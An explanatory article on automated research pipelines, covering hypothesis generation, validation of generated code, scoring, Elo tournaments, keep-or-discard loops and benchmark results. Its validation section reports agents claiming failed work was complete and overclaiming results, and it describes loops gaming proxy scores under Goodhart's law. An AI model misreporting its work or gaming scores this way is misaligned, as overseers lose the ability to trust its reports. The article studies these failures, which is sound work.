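# Automated research pipelines: how AI-proposed hypotheses are generated, validated and scored

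## What an automated research pipeline is and what makes a hypothesis valid

An automated research pipeline is a software system in which AI models propose research hypotheses, test them and score the results. People usually choose the topic and read the results. Most systems built since 2024 run on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write code. These systems are most advanced in fields such as machine learning, where experiments are themselves programs and are easy to rerun. Progress is slower in laboratory biology, medicine and the social sciences, where experiments take longer and evidence is mixed, according to the survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026).

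A hypothesis, in the strict sense, is a claim about the world or a method that some observation could show to be false. "This training method raises accuracy by at least one point on this dataset" is a hypothesis, but "this training method is a promising direction" is not, because no specific result would contradict it.

### The three stages

The generator takes a topic or question, often with some literature and a record of earlier attempts, and proposes one or more hypotheses, ideally with a plan for testing each. The validator takes a hypothesis and its plan and produces evidence by writing and running code, analysing data, looking for a proof or directing laboratory equipment. The evaluator uses that evidence to score the hypothesis, and the pipeline uses the score to rank, keep or discard it. Some evaluators also score hypotheses before they are tested, to decide which should get computing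 time.

The pipeline then returns the results and scores to the generator, which revises or drops its claims. This loop lets a failed experiment lead to a better one, but it also carries errors forward. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that early mistakes can grow in later stages. If a bug in the validator inflates one method's scores, the generator will propose more methods like it, and each will appear to have good evidence.

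Automated research pipelines divide the work into stages in different ways. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which moves from ideas through experiments and a written paper to an automated review. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes a system for questions of cause and effect that keeps its phases strictly separate. One group of agents (language models that act over many steps with tools) writes a study protocol, and the phase that writes the analysis code receives only the finished protocol. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) divides the work into 23 steps, each with a formal contract that lists its inputs, outputs and conditions for passing. One such condition is that at least two hypotheses are marked "falsifiable", though the mark's reliability depends on the model that assigns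 it. The developers settled on 23 steps by trial. With 12 steps, single model calls had too many jobs, and the effects of poor output compounded in later steps. With more than 30, too much of the system's work went into rebuilding context.

Other systems have hardly any separation between stages. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), each of nine copies of one model proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results, and imposing a fixed sequence of steps badly hurt their progress. This conflicts less with the experience of the 23-step system than it seems to, because that system has to carry a project from a topic through a literature search to hypotheses and code, while Anthropic's agents only had to improve a single score. A separate server supplied that score, so evaluation stayed outside the agents even though they handled the other stages themselves.

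Generator, validator and evaluator are best understood as roles, since one model can fill all three. When it does, the same misunderstanding can affect the hypothesis, the code and the score, with no independent check in the pipeline to reveal it.

### An example: smoothed labels and noisy labels

Suppose a generator proposes that label smoothing helps an image classifier more when the training labels are noisy. An image classifier is a program that learns to name what a picture shows, using example pictures with labels such as "dog" or "cat". Labels are noisy when some of them are wrong. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced label smoothing, which lowers the probability each training label assigns to its class from 100% to slightly less. This discourages overconfident predictions.

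With $K$ classes, write the label $y$ as a list that has a 1 for the named class and a 0 for every other. Smoothing at rate $r$ turns it into

$$y_{\text{smooth}} = (1-r)\,y + \frac{r}{K}.$$

*To Smooth or Not?* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three classes (dog, cat, deer) and $r = 0.3$. The label for a dog changes from [1, 0, 0] to [0.8, 0.1, 0.1].

The hypothesis compares two gains, so testing it requires four kinds of training run, with and without smoothing on both clean and noisy labels. In an invented example, smoothing raises the classifier's accuracy from 90.0% to 90.5% on clean labels, a gain of 0.5 points, and from 70.0% to 73.0% on noisy labels, a gain of 3 points. The hypothesis predicts that the gain on noisy labels minus the gain on clean labels is above zero, and here the difference is 2.5 points.

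### Four questions inside the word "valid"

Writers do not agree on what "valid" covers. *AutoResearch AI* uses validity for correctness and lists novelty separately, while in ordinary talk a "valid hypothesis" may be one that merely makes sense. Four separate questions hide in the word:

- Is the claim testable?
- Did the experiment test that claim?
- Is the claim true?
- Is it new, and not obvious?

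A claim can pass any three of these and fail the remaining one.

If the example were reworded as "label smoothing can help more under noise, given suitable settings", it would not be testable. No result could count against it, because a failed run would show only that the settings were unsuitable. This would be a problem even if the code ran the four-way comparison correctly, the claim were true and nobody had published it. The original wording is better but still imprecise, because it doesn't specify the amount of noise, the kind of noise or the amount of smoothing.

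Whether an experiment tests its hypothesis depends on implementation fidelity, the degree to which the code does what the hypothesis and method specify. Even a sharp, true and new hypothesis can go untested. For example, the hypothesis might be that smoothing helps more with noisy labels than with clean ones, but the code trains only on noisy labels. It finds the 3-point gain, and the pipeline reports a confirmation. That run shows only that smoothing helps under noise. It would have given the same result if the gain on clean labels were 4 points and the hypothesis were false. This kind of error is harder to notice than a crash, and Kong and colleagues list it among the recurring failures of automated research: the generated code runs but implements the wrong algorithm.

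A hypothesis can be false even when it is new and testable and correct code tests it faithfully. A neural network trained twice from different random starting points reaches slightly different accuracies, so a lucky set of runs can produce a difference that disappears when the experiment is repeated.

A claim may hold in one range and fail in another, as studies of label smoothing show. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) gave 20% of the training images in three standard datasets a randomly chosen label, left the test labels clean, and found that smoothing raised accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 70.86% without smoothing to 71.55% at a smoothing rate of 0.2, then fell to 70.59% at 0.6. Wei and colleagues later found that the advantage disappears when label noise is high.

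The reason is easiest to see with two classes. If a fraction $e$ of the labels flips to the other class, the average label already puts weight $e$ on the wrong class, which is exactly what smoothing at rate $2e$ would do. Noise smooths the labels by itself. Let $r^*$ be the best smoothing rate for clean labels. The rate that recovers the same classifier from noisy ones is then

$$r = \frac{r^* - 2e}{1 - 2e}.$$

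With $r^* = 0.2$, this gives a rate of about 0.11 at 5% noise, zero at 10% and about −0.33 at 20%. A negative rate moves the labels in the opposite direction. For example, at a rate of −0.3, the three-class label for a dog becomes [1.2, −0.1, −0.1].

So one validator can test moderate noise and report that smoothing helps, while another tests heavy noise and reports no benefit, without either making a mistake. The hypothesis in the running example holds for at most part of the noise range. Until it specifies a noise level, calling it true has no clear meaning, and validators can end up disputing the facts because the wording is loose.

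It also fails on novelty, meaning difference from what researchers have already published, because Lukasik and colleagues studied smoothing with noisy labels in 2020. The answer was not obvious then, since smoothing might help by preventing overconfidence in any one example, or hurt by adding further noise to every label. In their experiments, smoothing rates well above the noise rate unexpectedly worked better on the smaller image collections, although in theory the two rates should match for related correction methods.

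A hypothesis can be new without being informative. An example is the claim that, on a dataset released last week, a classifier learns less from labels that are half wrong than from correct ones. No paper contains this claim, an experiment can test it faithfully, and it is almost certainly true, but every informed reader would have predicted it. This defect is called triviality, which also covers results that follow from definitions alone.

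### What a score stands for

Each of the four questions would be easy to settle with ground truth, which is the correct answer, established independently of the system under test. For a single test picture, ground truth is the correct label. The hypothesis about label smoothing has no known answer, which is why anyone would run the experiment. Builders can sometimes create ground truth for part of the job. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* describes a system that generates synthetic data with known answers for each study protocol, then checks the analysis code against those answers before applying it to real data. This check can expose faulty code, but it cannot establish that the effect exists in the world.

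When ground truth is missing or expensive to obtain, a pipeline uses a proxy metric, a measurable score that stands in for the quality people want. For example, accuracy on one collection of photographs is a proxy for whether a method helps an image classifier. A method can score well by fitting the peculiarities of the examples its developers worked with, so researchers check results on held-out data, which they hide from the generator and use only for this purpose. The check becomes less reliable if the generator receives the held-out score after every round, because it then adjusts its proposals to that score.

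Many qualities have no numerical test, so pipelines often assess them with an LLM judge, a large language model that rates or compares outputs. For example, it might read a write-up of the label-smoothing experiment and rate its originality seven out of ten. An LLM judge can score almost anything, but its score is also a proxy, usually for a careful expert's opinion.

All these scores are subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is used as a target. Suppose the evaluator ranks proposals by the difference between the two gains, 2.5 points in the invented figures above. The generator can raise that number by finding a better way to smooth labels. It can also pick a training setting that lowers the unsmoothed classifier's accuracy on noisy labels from 70% to 65% while the smoothed one stays at 73%. The difference then rises to 7.5 points without revealing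 anything new about label smoothing. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because a loop that keeps whatever raises the score will settle on such a setting whenever it is easier to find than a real improvement.

### From the Automated Mathematician to language models

Automated discovery is about fifty years old. Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician (AM), from 1976, used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to build new mathematical concepts from old ones. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, some heuristics led the program toward plausible hypotheses and definitions, while others rated the results for "interestingness", so AM both generated ideas and evaluated them. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) reconstructs how AM reached prime numbers. AM found that some factorizations of numbers, but not most, were pairs, and it made a concept out of the numbers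 that factor in this way. By restricting addition to primes, it then reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians had known of both for centuries. Part of the achievement also came from Lenat's interpretation of the output, since AM had produced a class of lists made up of one repeated symbol and Lenat named that class "Numbers".

*The Automation of Science* (King, Rowland and colleagues, 2009) describes Adam, a Robot Scientist that tested its own hypotheses with physical experiments. Adam's database listed some yeast enzymes without the genes that encode them, so Adam proposed which genes those were. It then grew yeast strains that lacked the suspected genes and measured how well they grew. Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and 12 hypotheses with no earlier evidence behind them passed the usual statistical threshold. For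 one enzyme, the team purified the proteins from three suspected genes and tested them by hand, and this more direct method confirmed the robot's conclusions. A literature search then found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 hypotheses that was missing from Adam's incomplete database, so those six were true but not new. The team used them as a positive control, a check that a method finds answers already on record.

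AM and Adam depended on formal descriptions of their fields that people had written in advance. Language models loosened that requirement, and from 2024 systems such as The AI Scientist combined idea generation, coding, experiments and paper writing in a single run. By August 2026 Anthropic was testing whether agents could find ways to train deception and similar faults out of other models.

### Why checking is the scarce step

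Automated pipelines can now produce papers cheaply and quickly. Kong and colleagues cite a cost of roughly $15 per paper for The AI Scientist, and describe FARS, a system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or nine and a half days. If an expert needed one working day to check each paper, checking all of them would take 100 working days.

In April 2026 Anthropic suggested that large numbers of cheap experiments might make up for poor judgement about which ideas to try in alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. It said that the main bottleneck, which used to be the supply of promising ideas, "could become evaluation", meaning making sure that experiments are sound enough to trust. This is a conjecture from a single study, on a problem that Anthropic chose because success could be measured by one objective number. Most research questions have no such measure,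 so evaluation is likely to be a tighter constraint for them.

*AutoResearch AI* reports that current systems across the field are strong at searching, drafting and coding, but much weaker at validating results and rejecting weak directions. How much harm this does depends on how people use the output. A 2026 paper, *automated alignment is harder than you think*, argues that automated alignment research could produce catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if no AI agent sabotages the work.

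Machines can check hypotheses as well as propose them, and checking is easiest when a claim comes with a program that anyone can rerun. Even then, reproducing a result may not test the hypothesis. If the code for the label-smoothing experiment leaves out the clean-label runs, a rerun will reproduce the 3-point gain but still lack the comparison that the hypothesis requires.

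## The generator: producing hypotheses and making them testable

The generator determines what share of the hypotheses entering the rest of the pipeline are true. Suppose it proposes 1,000 hypotheses, 100 of them true, and the validator accepts 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones. The validator then accepts 80 true hypotheses and 45 false ones, so its precision, the share of accepted hypotheses that are true, is 64%. If only 10 of the 1,000 were true, the same validator would accept 8 true hypotheses and about 50 false ones, and its precision would drop to 14%.

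The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of proposed claims that are true. A generator can raise it by proposing safe claims, such as that a classifier learns less when half its labels are wrong, so a high base rate doesn't prove that the ideas are good. Builders rarely know the base rate, because measuring it would require testing a random sample of everything the generator proposed, including the ideas it ranked last.

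### Asking a model, with and without the literature

The simplest method is direct prompting, which means giving a model a topic or problem and asking for hypotheses. The model tends to return claims that resemble the research ideas in its training text. The method doesn't check whether they are true or already published. Human judges have nonetheless rated such ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. Kong and colleagues point out that an idea's value is hard to judge when it is proposed, because it depends on experiments nobody has run yet. Some developers therefore filter the ideas. Spark, a system covered in Kong and colleagues' survey, scores them with a judge model trained on 600,000 peer reviews, which favors the kinds of ideas reviewers have tended to praise.

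Retrieval gives the model papers to read before it proposes anything. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) condenses 256,227 AI papers into short entries, which are either "insights" (findings with the conditions under which they hold) or "problems" (obstacles and open questions). For knowledge distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, 1,063 papers become 366 entries that are less than a hundredth of the original length, so an agent can read them all before it starts.

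The agent then checks whether later work has solved the recorded problems, and picks one that still looks open. It searches its own field and others for an insight that might help, and writes down what would have to be true for the insight to carry over. Next, it searches for close earlier work using at least three differently worded queries, and revises or replaces the idea if its core already exists. Finally, it produces an Idea Card, which must include a brief test plan and the conditions under which the idea would fail.

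This procedure selects for problems that papers describe and for connections that look plausible in theory. Across 38 fields, proposals from Liu and colleagues' system scored higher than those from adapted rival systems on contribution, importance and novelty. Two LLM judges assigned these scores after reading the proposals, so the scores are weak evidence of how many of the hypotheses are true.

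### The co-scientist's tournament

Google's AI co-scientist makes hypotheses compete. A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language, and a Supervisor agent hands out the work to six kinds of specialised agent, all running on Google's Gemini model. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe their jobs:

- Generation reads the literature, simulates debates among experts and writes the first hypotheses.
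- Reflection acts as peer reviewer. It discards obvious failures quickly, reviews the rest with web search, and can break a hypothesis into its assumptions to check each one separately.
- Ranking runs the tournament.
- Proximity measures how similar the hypotheses are and groups near-duplicates.
- Evolution combines, simplifies or deliberately departs from the leading hypotheses. It always writes a new hypothesis and leaves the old one in place, so a bad revision cannot damage a good idea.
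- Meta-review summarises the criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' prompts.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1200. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, the standard formula gives A's expected chance of winning as

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their current ratings. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more when the win was unexpected. Two newcomers have even chances, and with a common step size of 32 the winner moves to 1216 and the loser to 1184. A hypothesis at 1400 should beat one at 1200 about 76% of the time. Leading hypotheses meet in debates of several turns, while weaker ones get a single comparison.

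A Gemini model conducts the debate and picks the winner, so the tournament selects for claims that hold up in a debate judged by the model that wrote them. Ratings are also relative, so one hypothesis finishes first even if every hypothesis in the pool is false. Over 203 research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more computation, but Gottweis and colleagues caution that the system awards these ratings itself and that they may favour qualities unrelated to accuracy. They did find that higher-rated answers were more often correct on GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, where the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This relationship may not hold for open hypotheses, which don't come with a correct answer among four options.

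Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) uses most of its computation for verification, meaning checks against literature and databases. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that removed components one at a time, in which search access for the Reflection agent prevented hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. But published literature includes few failed experiments, so the system can propose something that several laboratories have already tried without success.

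The 2026 paper also reports laboratory tests on acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of 30 top-ranked drug candidates, and three of the five reduced the viability of leukaemia cells in a dish. Experts also chose three drugs from a separate list of drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. These results don't show the generator's base rate of success, because the tournament and then the experts had already filtered the candidates, and nobody tested the rejected ones.

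### The keep-or-discard loop

In a keep-or-discard loop, an experiment determines whether each proposed change is kept. The best-known example is *autoresearch*, a short script that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. A model reads a training program and the history of earlier attempts, then proposes one change to the code. The script trains with that change for about five minutes and compares the new score with the old one. If the score improved, the script keeps the change and the next attempt builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the previous version. According to Fortune (2026), a user named Lütke said that an overnight run of 37 experiments improved performance by 19%.

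Each attempt is a small hypothesis, "this edit improves this score in this program", which the loop tests immediately. But the loop selects for short-term gains on one number, so it discards changes that help only after an hour of training or only alongside another change that nobody has tried yet.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, used this loop to compare six models, each of which ran Karpathy's task for 100 rounds. Their definitions are simple enough to count:

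- *Valueness* is the share of proposals that the loop kept.
- *Exact-match novelty* is the share that did not set the same variables to the same values as an earlier proposal in the run.
- *Variable-level novelty* is the share that changed a variable, or a combination of variables, that the run had not changed before.
- *H-novelty* (for "historical") is the share for which the model's written reasoning did not credit a specific outside source, or went beyond what that source supports.

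If a run has tried a smoothing rate of 0.1 and then tries 0.2, the new proposal counts as novel under exact-match novelty but not under variable-level novelty. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, labelled the novelty of each proposal, and the researchers checked its labels by hand. The last column below counts proposals that changed the same variables as the previous one.

| Model | Valueness | Exact-match novelty | Variable-level novelty | H-novelty | Same variables as last time |
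|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.40 | n/a | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.94 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 | n/a | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 16 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 22 |

About three-quarters of each model's proposals failed, and nearly all the proposals were new in the narrow sense. The models differed in how widely they searched. GPT-5.5 once changed the same variables 13 times in a row, while DeepSeek V4 Pro kept switching variables but returned to earlier ones 60 times. The H-novelty column deserves little weight because a proposal that borrows an idea without attribution gets full credit for it.

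Variable-level novelty correlated with better final results (0.79) and valueness with worse ones (−0.63), but with six models, neither correlation reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Valueness counts a tiny gain the same as a large one, which makes its negative correlation less surprising. Zhao and colleagues also report that proposals with new variables made up 37.0% of all rounds but 62.8% of the total improvement. Timing could explain part of this, because every variable is new at the start of a run, when the easy gains are still available. The study did not force any model to search more widely, so it cannot show whether doing so would help.

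### Why parallel generators converge

Running more generators in parallel widens the search less than one might expect, because copies of one model share the same training and tend to produce the same ideas. Kong and colleagues cite a study, "Artificial Hivemind", which found that LLM ideas cluster in narrow regions, possibly because of the models themselves, in which case adding agents will not solve the problem. Interaction between agents makes it worse. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes agents as caught between unverified new paths and a consensus that only appears rigorous.

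Researchers usually measure the narrowing by sorting ideas into categories and computing the Shannon entropy of the result,

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of ideas in category $i$. Take 20 ideas for coping with noisy labels, in four categories: changing the loss function, filtering the data, changing the network and adjusting the learning rate. With five ideas in each, every share is 0.25 and $H = 4 \times 0.25 \times 2 = 2$ bits, the most that four categories allow. If 17 ideas adjust the learning rate and the other categories have one each, then

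$$H = 0.85 \times 0.234 + 3 \times 0.05 \times 4.322 \approx 0.85 \text{ bits}.$$

The effective number of categories is $2^H$. It falls from 4 to 1.8, although the generator has still produced 20 ideas. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give $H$ in nats, and the effective number is then $e^H$.

In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the accepted edits of a keep-or-discard loop into nine categories, which they had fixed in advance using logs from other systems. As the loop tuned a small model to follow instructions, the entropy of the edits across these categories fell from 1.76 nats at round 30 to 1.18 at round 300, equivalent to a drop from 5.8 equally used categories to 3.3. The text of the edits stayed as varied as before, so tracking only which lines of code changed would not have revealed this narrowing.

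A search should converge once it has found the best method, so a fall in entropy alone does not show that anything went wrong. He and colleagues therefore tested the improved programs on data outside the loop. Across four tasks, only 38 to 49% of the gain inside the loop carried over. They also ran a version that drew edits at random from a pool the model had written in its first round. On their small pretraining task, random edits gained about half as much inside the loop (0.073 nats per token against 0.142), but 78% of that gain carried over, against 41% for the adaptive loop. The gains outside the loop were therefore nearly equal, at 0.057 and 0.058 nats per token. On the other three tasks, the random version achieved 81 to 93% of the adaptive loop's gain outside the loop. Most of the extra gain from 300 rounds of adaptation was therefore limited to the score used inside the loop.

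Other systems narrow in a similar way, with different consequences. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tracks entropy over a sliding window of 41 methods in ten runs, each targeting a different fault in a model's behaviour. Most runs settled on a single mechanism part-way through, and the work after that point added only about a fifth of the final score. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), agents with a shared leaderboard converged on one pretrained model, and entropy fell from about 2.8 to 0.8 within 400 experiments. It later rose to 3.8, after "diversity budgets" pushed the agents to explore again.

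Raising the temperature, the setting that makes a model's word choices more random, varied the edits only a little. When He and colleagues raised it from 0.7 to 1.2, final entropy rose from 1.18 to just 1.24 nats. The model still had a strong tendency to adjust optimisers and learning rates, which the keep rule reinforced.

Two other changes worked better. One reweights each candidate in inverse proportion to its category's share of the last 20 accepted edits, so a candidate from a category with a 5% share becomes ten times as likely to run as one from a category with a 50% share. The other stores the last 200 accepted edits and rejects any proposal whose description is too similar to one of them. Together they raised the average share of gains that carried over, from 44% to 71%, and reduced the gain inside the loop by little more than 1%. Builders can also give agents different starting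 directions.

### From a vague idea to a testable claim

Even a varied set of ideas is of little use if no result could count against them. The hypothesis "KIRA6 works against leukaemia cells" doesn't specify which cells it covers, and the results in the 2026 co-scientist paper show that whether the drug is selective for leukaemia depends on that choice. KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia cell line, KG-1a, at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, 18 times lower than the 180 nanomolar needed for a non-leukaemic control line. Two other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug was weaker against them than against the control cells.

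A testable claim fixes seven things before the experiment. For the hypothesis that label smoothing helps more when labels are noisy, they could be:

| Part | Choice |
|---|---|
| Population | ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes |
| Intervention | Label smoothing at rate 0.1 |
| Comparison | The same training without smoothing, both with the original labels and with 20% of labels switched at random to a wrong class |
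| Metric | Accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures, averaged over ten training runs per condition |
| Direction | Smoothing gains more with noisy labels |
| Minimum effect | At least 1 percentage point more |
| Refuting result | A 95% confidence interval for the difference that lies wholly below 1 point |

Write $A$ for average accuracy. The quantity to estimate is the difference between the two gains:

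$$D = (A_{\text{noisy, smoothed}} - A_{\text{noisy, plain}}) - (A_{\text{clean, smoothed}} - A_{\text{clean, plain}}).$$

The invented accuracies from earlier give $D = 2.5$ points. Suppose accuracy varies between identical runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With ten runs in each of the four conditions, the standard error of $D$ is $\sqrt{4 \times 0.5^2 / 10} \approx 0.32$, and the 95% interval is roughly 1.9 to 3.1, so the claim passes. If $D$ were 0.2, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 0.8 and refute the claim, even though smoothing did slightly better under noise. If $D$ were 1.2, the interval would run from 0.6 to 1.8, and the pipeline should report the result as inconclusive.

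Without a minimum effect, any disappointing result could be explained away as a real but small effect. The minimum should be based on what would matter to someone choosing a training method, and the validator can use it to work out how many runs are needed. Fixing the noise level at 20% also narrows the claim, since a failure at 40% would not refute it.

Models can fill in these parts, and a generator can draft many precise claims and then select among them. The co-scientist includes testability in its default criteria, and InsightPro's cards require failure conditions. However, a failure condition can still be too vague to test if it uses a phrase like "suitable settings".

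### Why the claim comes before the results

Experimental results support a precise claim much less if the generator wrote the claim after seeing them. Suppose the pipeline tries three noise levels, three smoothing rates and two networks, which makes 18 versions of the experiment. Suppose smoothing makes no difference in any of them, but each has a 5% chance of showing an effect by luck. If the versions were independent, the chance of at least one false success would be $1 - 0.95^{18}$, or about 60%. If the generator then picks a lucky version and writes a claim to match, the claim will be specific, falsifiable in form and apparently confirmed. Someone who reads only the claim and the chosen experiment can't tell that the pipeline ran 17 others.

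The remedy is easy to implement in software. The pipeline saves the claim, a frozen description of the method and the rule for interpreting the result before the validator starts. Liu and colleagues apply a version of this safeguard before any experiment takes place. Once a selected Idea Card goes forward for development, its problem, claim and mechanism stay fixed. If new evidence calls for a different core mechanism, the proposal goes back to the idea stage.

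A pipeline can still learn from its results. If the runs suggest that smoothing helps only below 10% noise, that is a reasonable new hypothesis, but it needs new training runs because the old ones suggested it. Keep-or-discard loops tend to skip this step. The model describes each edit before the run, but a general lesson such as "regularisation matters more than learning rate for small models" appears only when someone looks back over 300 rounds. To claim it, the pipeline would have to write it down with all seven parts and test it on runs that did not suggest it.

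## Validating generated code: does the experiment test the stated hypothesis?

Even if a pipeline sets its hypothesis before the run, the experiment can still test something else. The validator may write hundreds of lines of code to turn a paragraph of English into an experiment, and many of those lines specify details that the paragraph left open. Any of them can change what the experiment measures without causing an error.

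Checks on generated code form a ladder, in which each higher check costs more and catches faults that the lower ones let through.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The code runs | Crashes, missing files, misused libraries | Any wrong answer that arrives without an error message |
| Its outputs are correct | Wrong calculations, wherever someone knows the right answer | Errors in untested cases, and right numbers from the wrong method |
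| It implements the stated method | Swapped algorithms, skipped steps, undisclosed additions | A faithful experiment that cannot settle the claim |
| Its result bears on the claim | Missing comparisons, broken baselines, tasks too easy to show a difference | A false claim that passed by luck |

For example, if the plan itself leaves out the clean-label runs of the label-smoothing experiment, the code can pass the first three checks, and only the last would catch the omission.

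### Code that runs and code that is right

The benchmark *ScienceAgentBench* contains 102 data-analysis tasks taken from 44 peer-reviewed papers. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that one configuration of Anthropic's Claude, which could debug its own programs, produced code that ran on 92.2% of the tasks but succeeded on only 32.4%. Even these figures come from the best of three attempts.

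When a program crashes, the model can use the error message to fix it, but a wrong number usually comes with no warning. *SciNav* (2026) notes that the share of programs that run depends closely on the number of debugging steps. More debugging can therefore raise that share without raising the share of programs that produce correct results.

Models from 2025 did little better on the benchmark's public leaderboard, where OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 33.3%, and GPT-5 scored 30.4%. Errors in the benchmark caused a few of the failures. *D3-Gym* (2026) corrected the instructions or reference answers for 12 tasks, but this usually changed the number of tasks a model solved by only one or two.

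Success rates on newer tests have risen quickly. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks from researchers' own work. When it was released, Terminal-Bench reported a top score of 30.0%, by Claude Opus 5. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* leaderboard later put GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, at 68.1%. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can recover a paper's results by rerunning its released code, and the benchmark's maintainers have declared it solved.

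Agents still struggle with larger jobs. *FrontierChallenge* (2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows, each with a list of required files, figures and numbers. The best configurations completed only 20 of them, although the highest average score was 87.9 out of 100. In electrochemistry the average reached 94.9, but no configuration completed any task. In 75.5% of the failed runs that used the Claude Code harness, the agent still claimed at the end that the work was complete. Overclaiming was also a problem in *K-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientists' real requests. It was the most common fault there, and judges marked it in 31.4% of assessments.

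An agent's own report is poor evidence that its experiment worked. *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which agents rebuild a key experiment from a published paper using the software of its field. The evaluator deletes all outputs of the agent's code, reruns the code in a clean environment without internet access, and scores only the new outputs. Among ten configurations, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the best one fully reproduced 13 of 93 experiments, and 71 experiments were not fully reproduced by any configuration. Agents often built and ran a reasonable model but failed to produce evidence that supported the paper's claim.

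### Tests that accept wrong answers

Output checks are only as reliable as the tests they use. *Veritas* (2026) checks tests by running them on solutions with known faults, including "near-misses" that are almost right. On 89 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, the tests accepted the correct solutions and rejected every near-miss. On 33 others, they rejected an agent that took no action, but they caught only 53% of near-misses on average. On another 24, they could not distinguish a correct run from one in which the agent did nothing. Tests can also be too strict, and *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cites evidence that some reject working code.

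Wen and Liu (2026), in *Autonomous Science Bench*, build such controls into their tasks, where agents choose which laboratory measurements to buy and then predict the rest. An agent that does nothing must score zero, a reference solution must pass, and a predictor that buys no measurements must fail. While preparing a task on biosensors, they found that counting the changes in each variant ranked the later variants well, scoring 0.729 where a perfect ranking scores 1. The original scientists had used a model to choose those variants, which left a pattern in the data. Wen and Liu therefore took their held-out variants from an earlier round.

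Unit tests check one small piece of code against a known answer. For label smoothing with three classes and a rate of 0.3, the smoothed label for a dog must be [0.8, 0.1, 0.1]. Code that divides the whole 0.3 between the two other classes gives [0.7, 0.15, 0.15]. This code runs without an error message, but its actual smoothing rate is 0.45. Pieces that pass their unit tests can still fail when combined. Zhang and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, solved 26.0% of the subproblems in a scientific coding benchmark but only 4.6% of the full problems.

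Many errors involve quantities that have no reference answer. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that read and ran the code behind statistical analyses. The code ran, but the reviewer found data loaded in reverse order, observations dropped without warning, and a yearly cycle of 365 days applied to markets that trade on about 252 days a year.

Some of these faults follow recognisable patterns, so a program can search for them. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that looks for 66 patterns, including data leakage (the use of information from test data during training). On purpose-built examples, the tool was right 97.7% of the time. On human-labelled notebooks from the competition site Kaggle, it found every case of one kind of leakage, but about a third of its warnings were false. On a held-out set of published papers, 46% of its warnings were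 false. Such a tool is therefore useful for showing reviewers where to look, but not for rejecting experiments automatically.

### Comparing the code with the written method

Checking whether code implements the stated method means reading the two side by side. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests how well models do this, using 92 real mismatches between papers and their code and 543 more created with GPT-5. In one real case, the paper describes two values that rescale and shift the signal in a network layer, but the code restricts both to between 0 and 1, which the paper never mentions.

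The best of 22 models found 46.7% of the real mismatches. A warning from a model was much more reliable than the absence of one. The researchers checked extra warnings on 20 papers by hand and found that 94.1% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.7% of those from GPT-5 were correct. Suppose 30% of a validator's programs contain one mismatch, and a model finds 46.7% of those mismatches with no false alarms. A program in which the model reports no problem still has about a 19% chance of containing a mismatch. The 22 models did not include the strongest ones of late 2026, so current figures may be better.

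Models did worst on steps that appear in the code but not in the paper. Every program contains many undocumented details, and the reader has to decide which ones matter. In the label-smoothing experiment, a lower learning rate in the smoothed runs would be easy to overlook but could explain the whole gain.

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) audited 75 papers written by five automated systems about problems in computer systems. They reran each paper's code to check the reported score, and had several LLM judges vote on whether the method section described that code.

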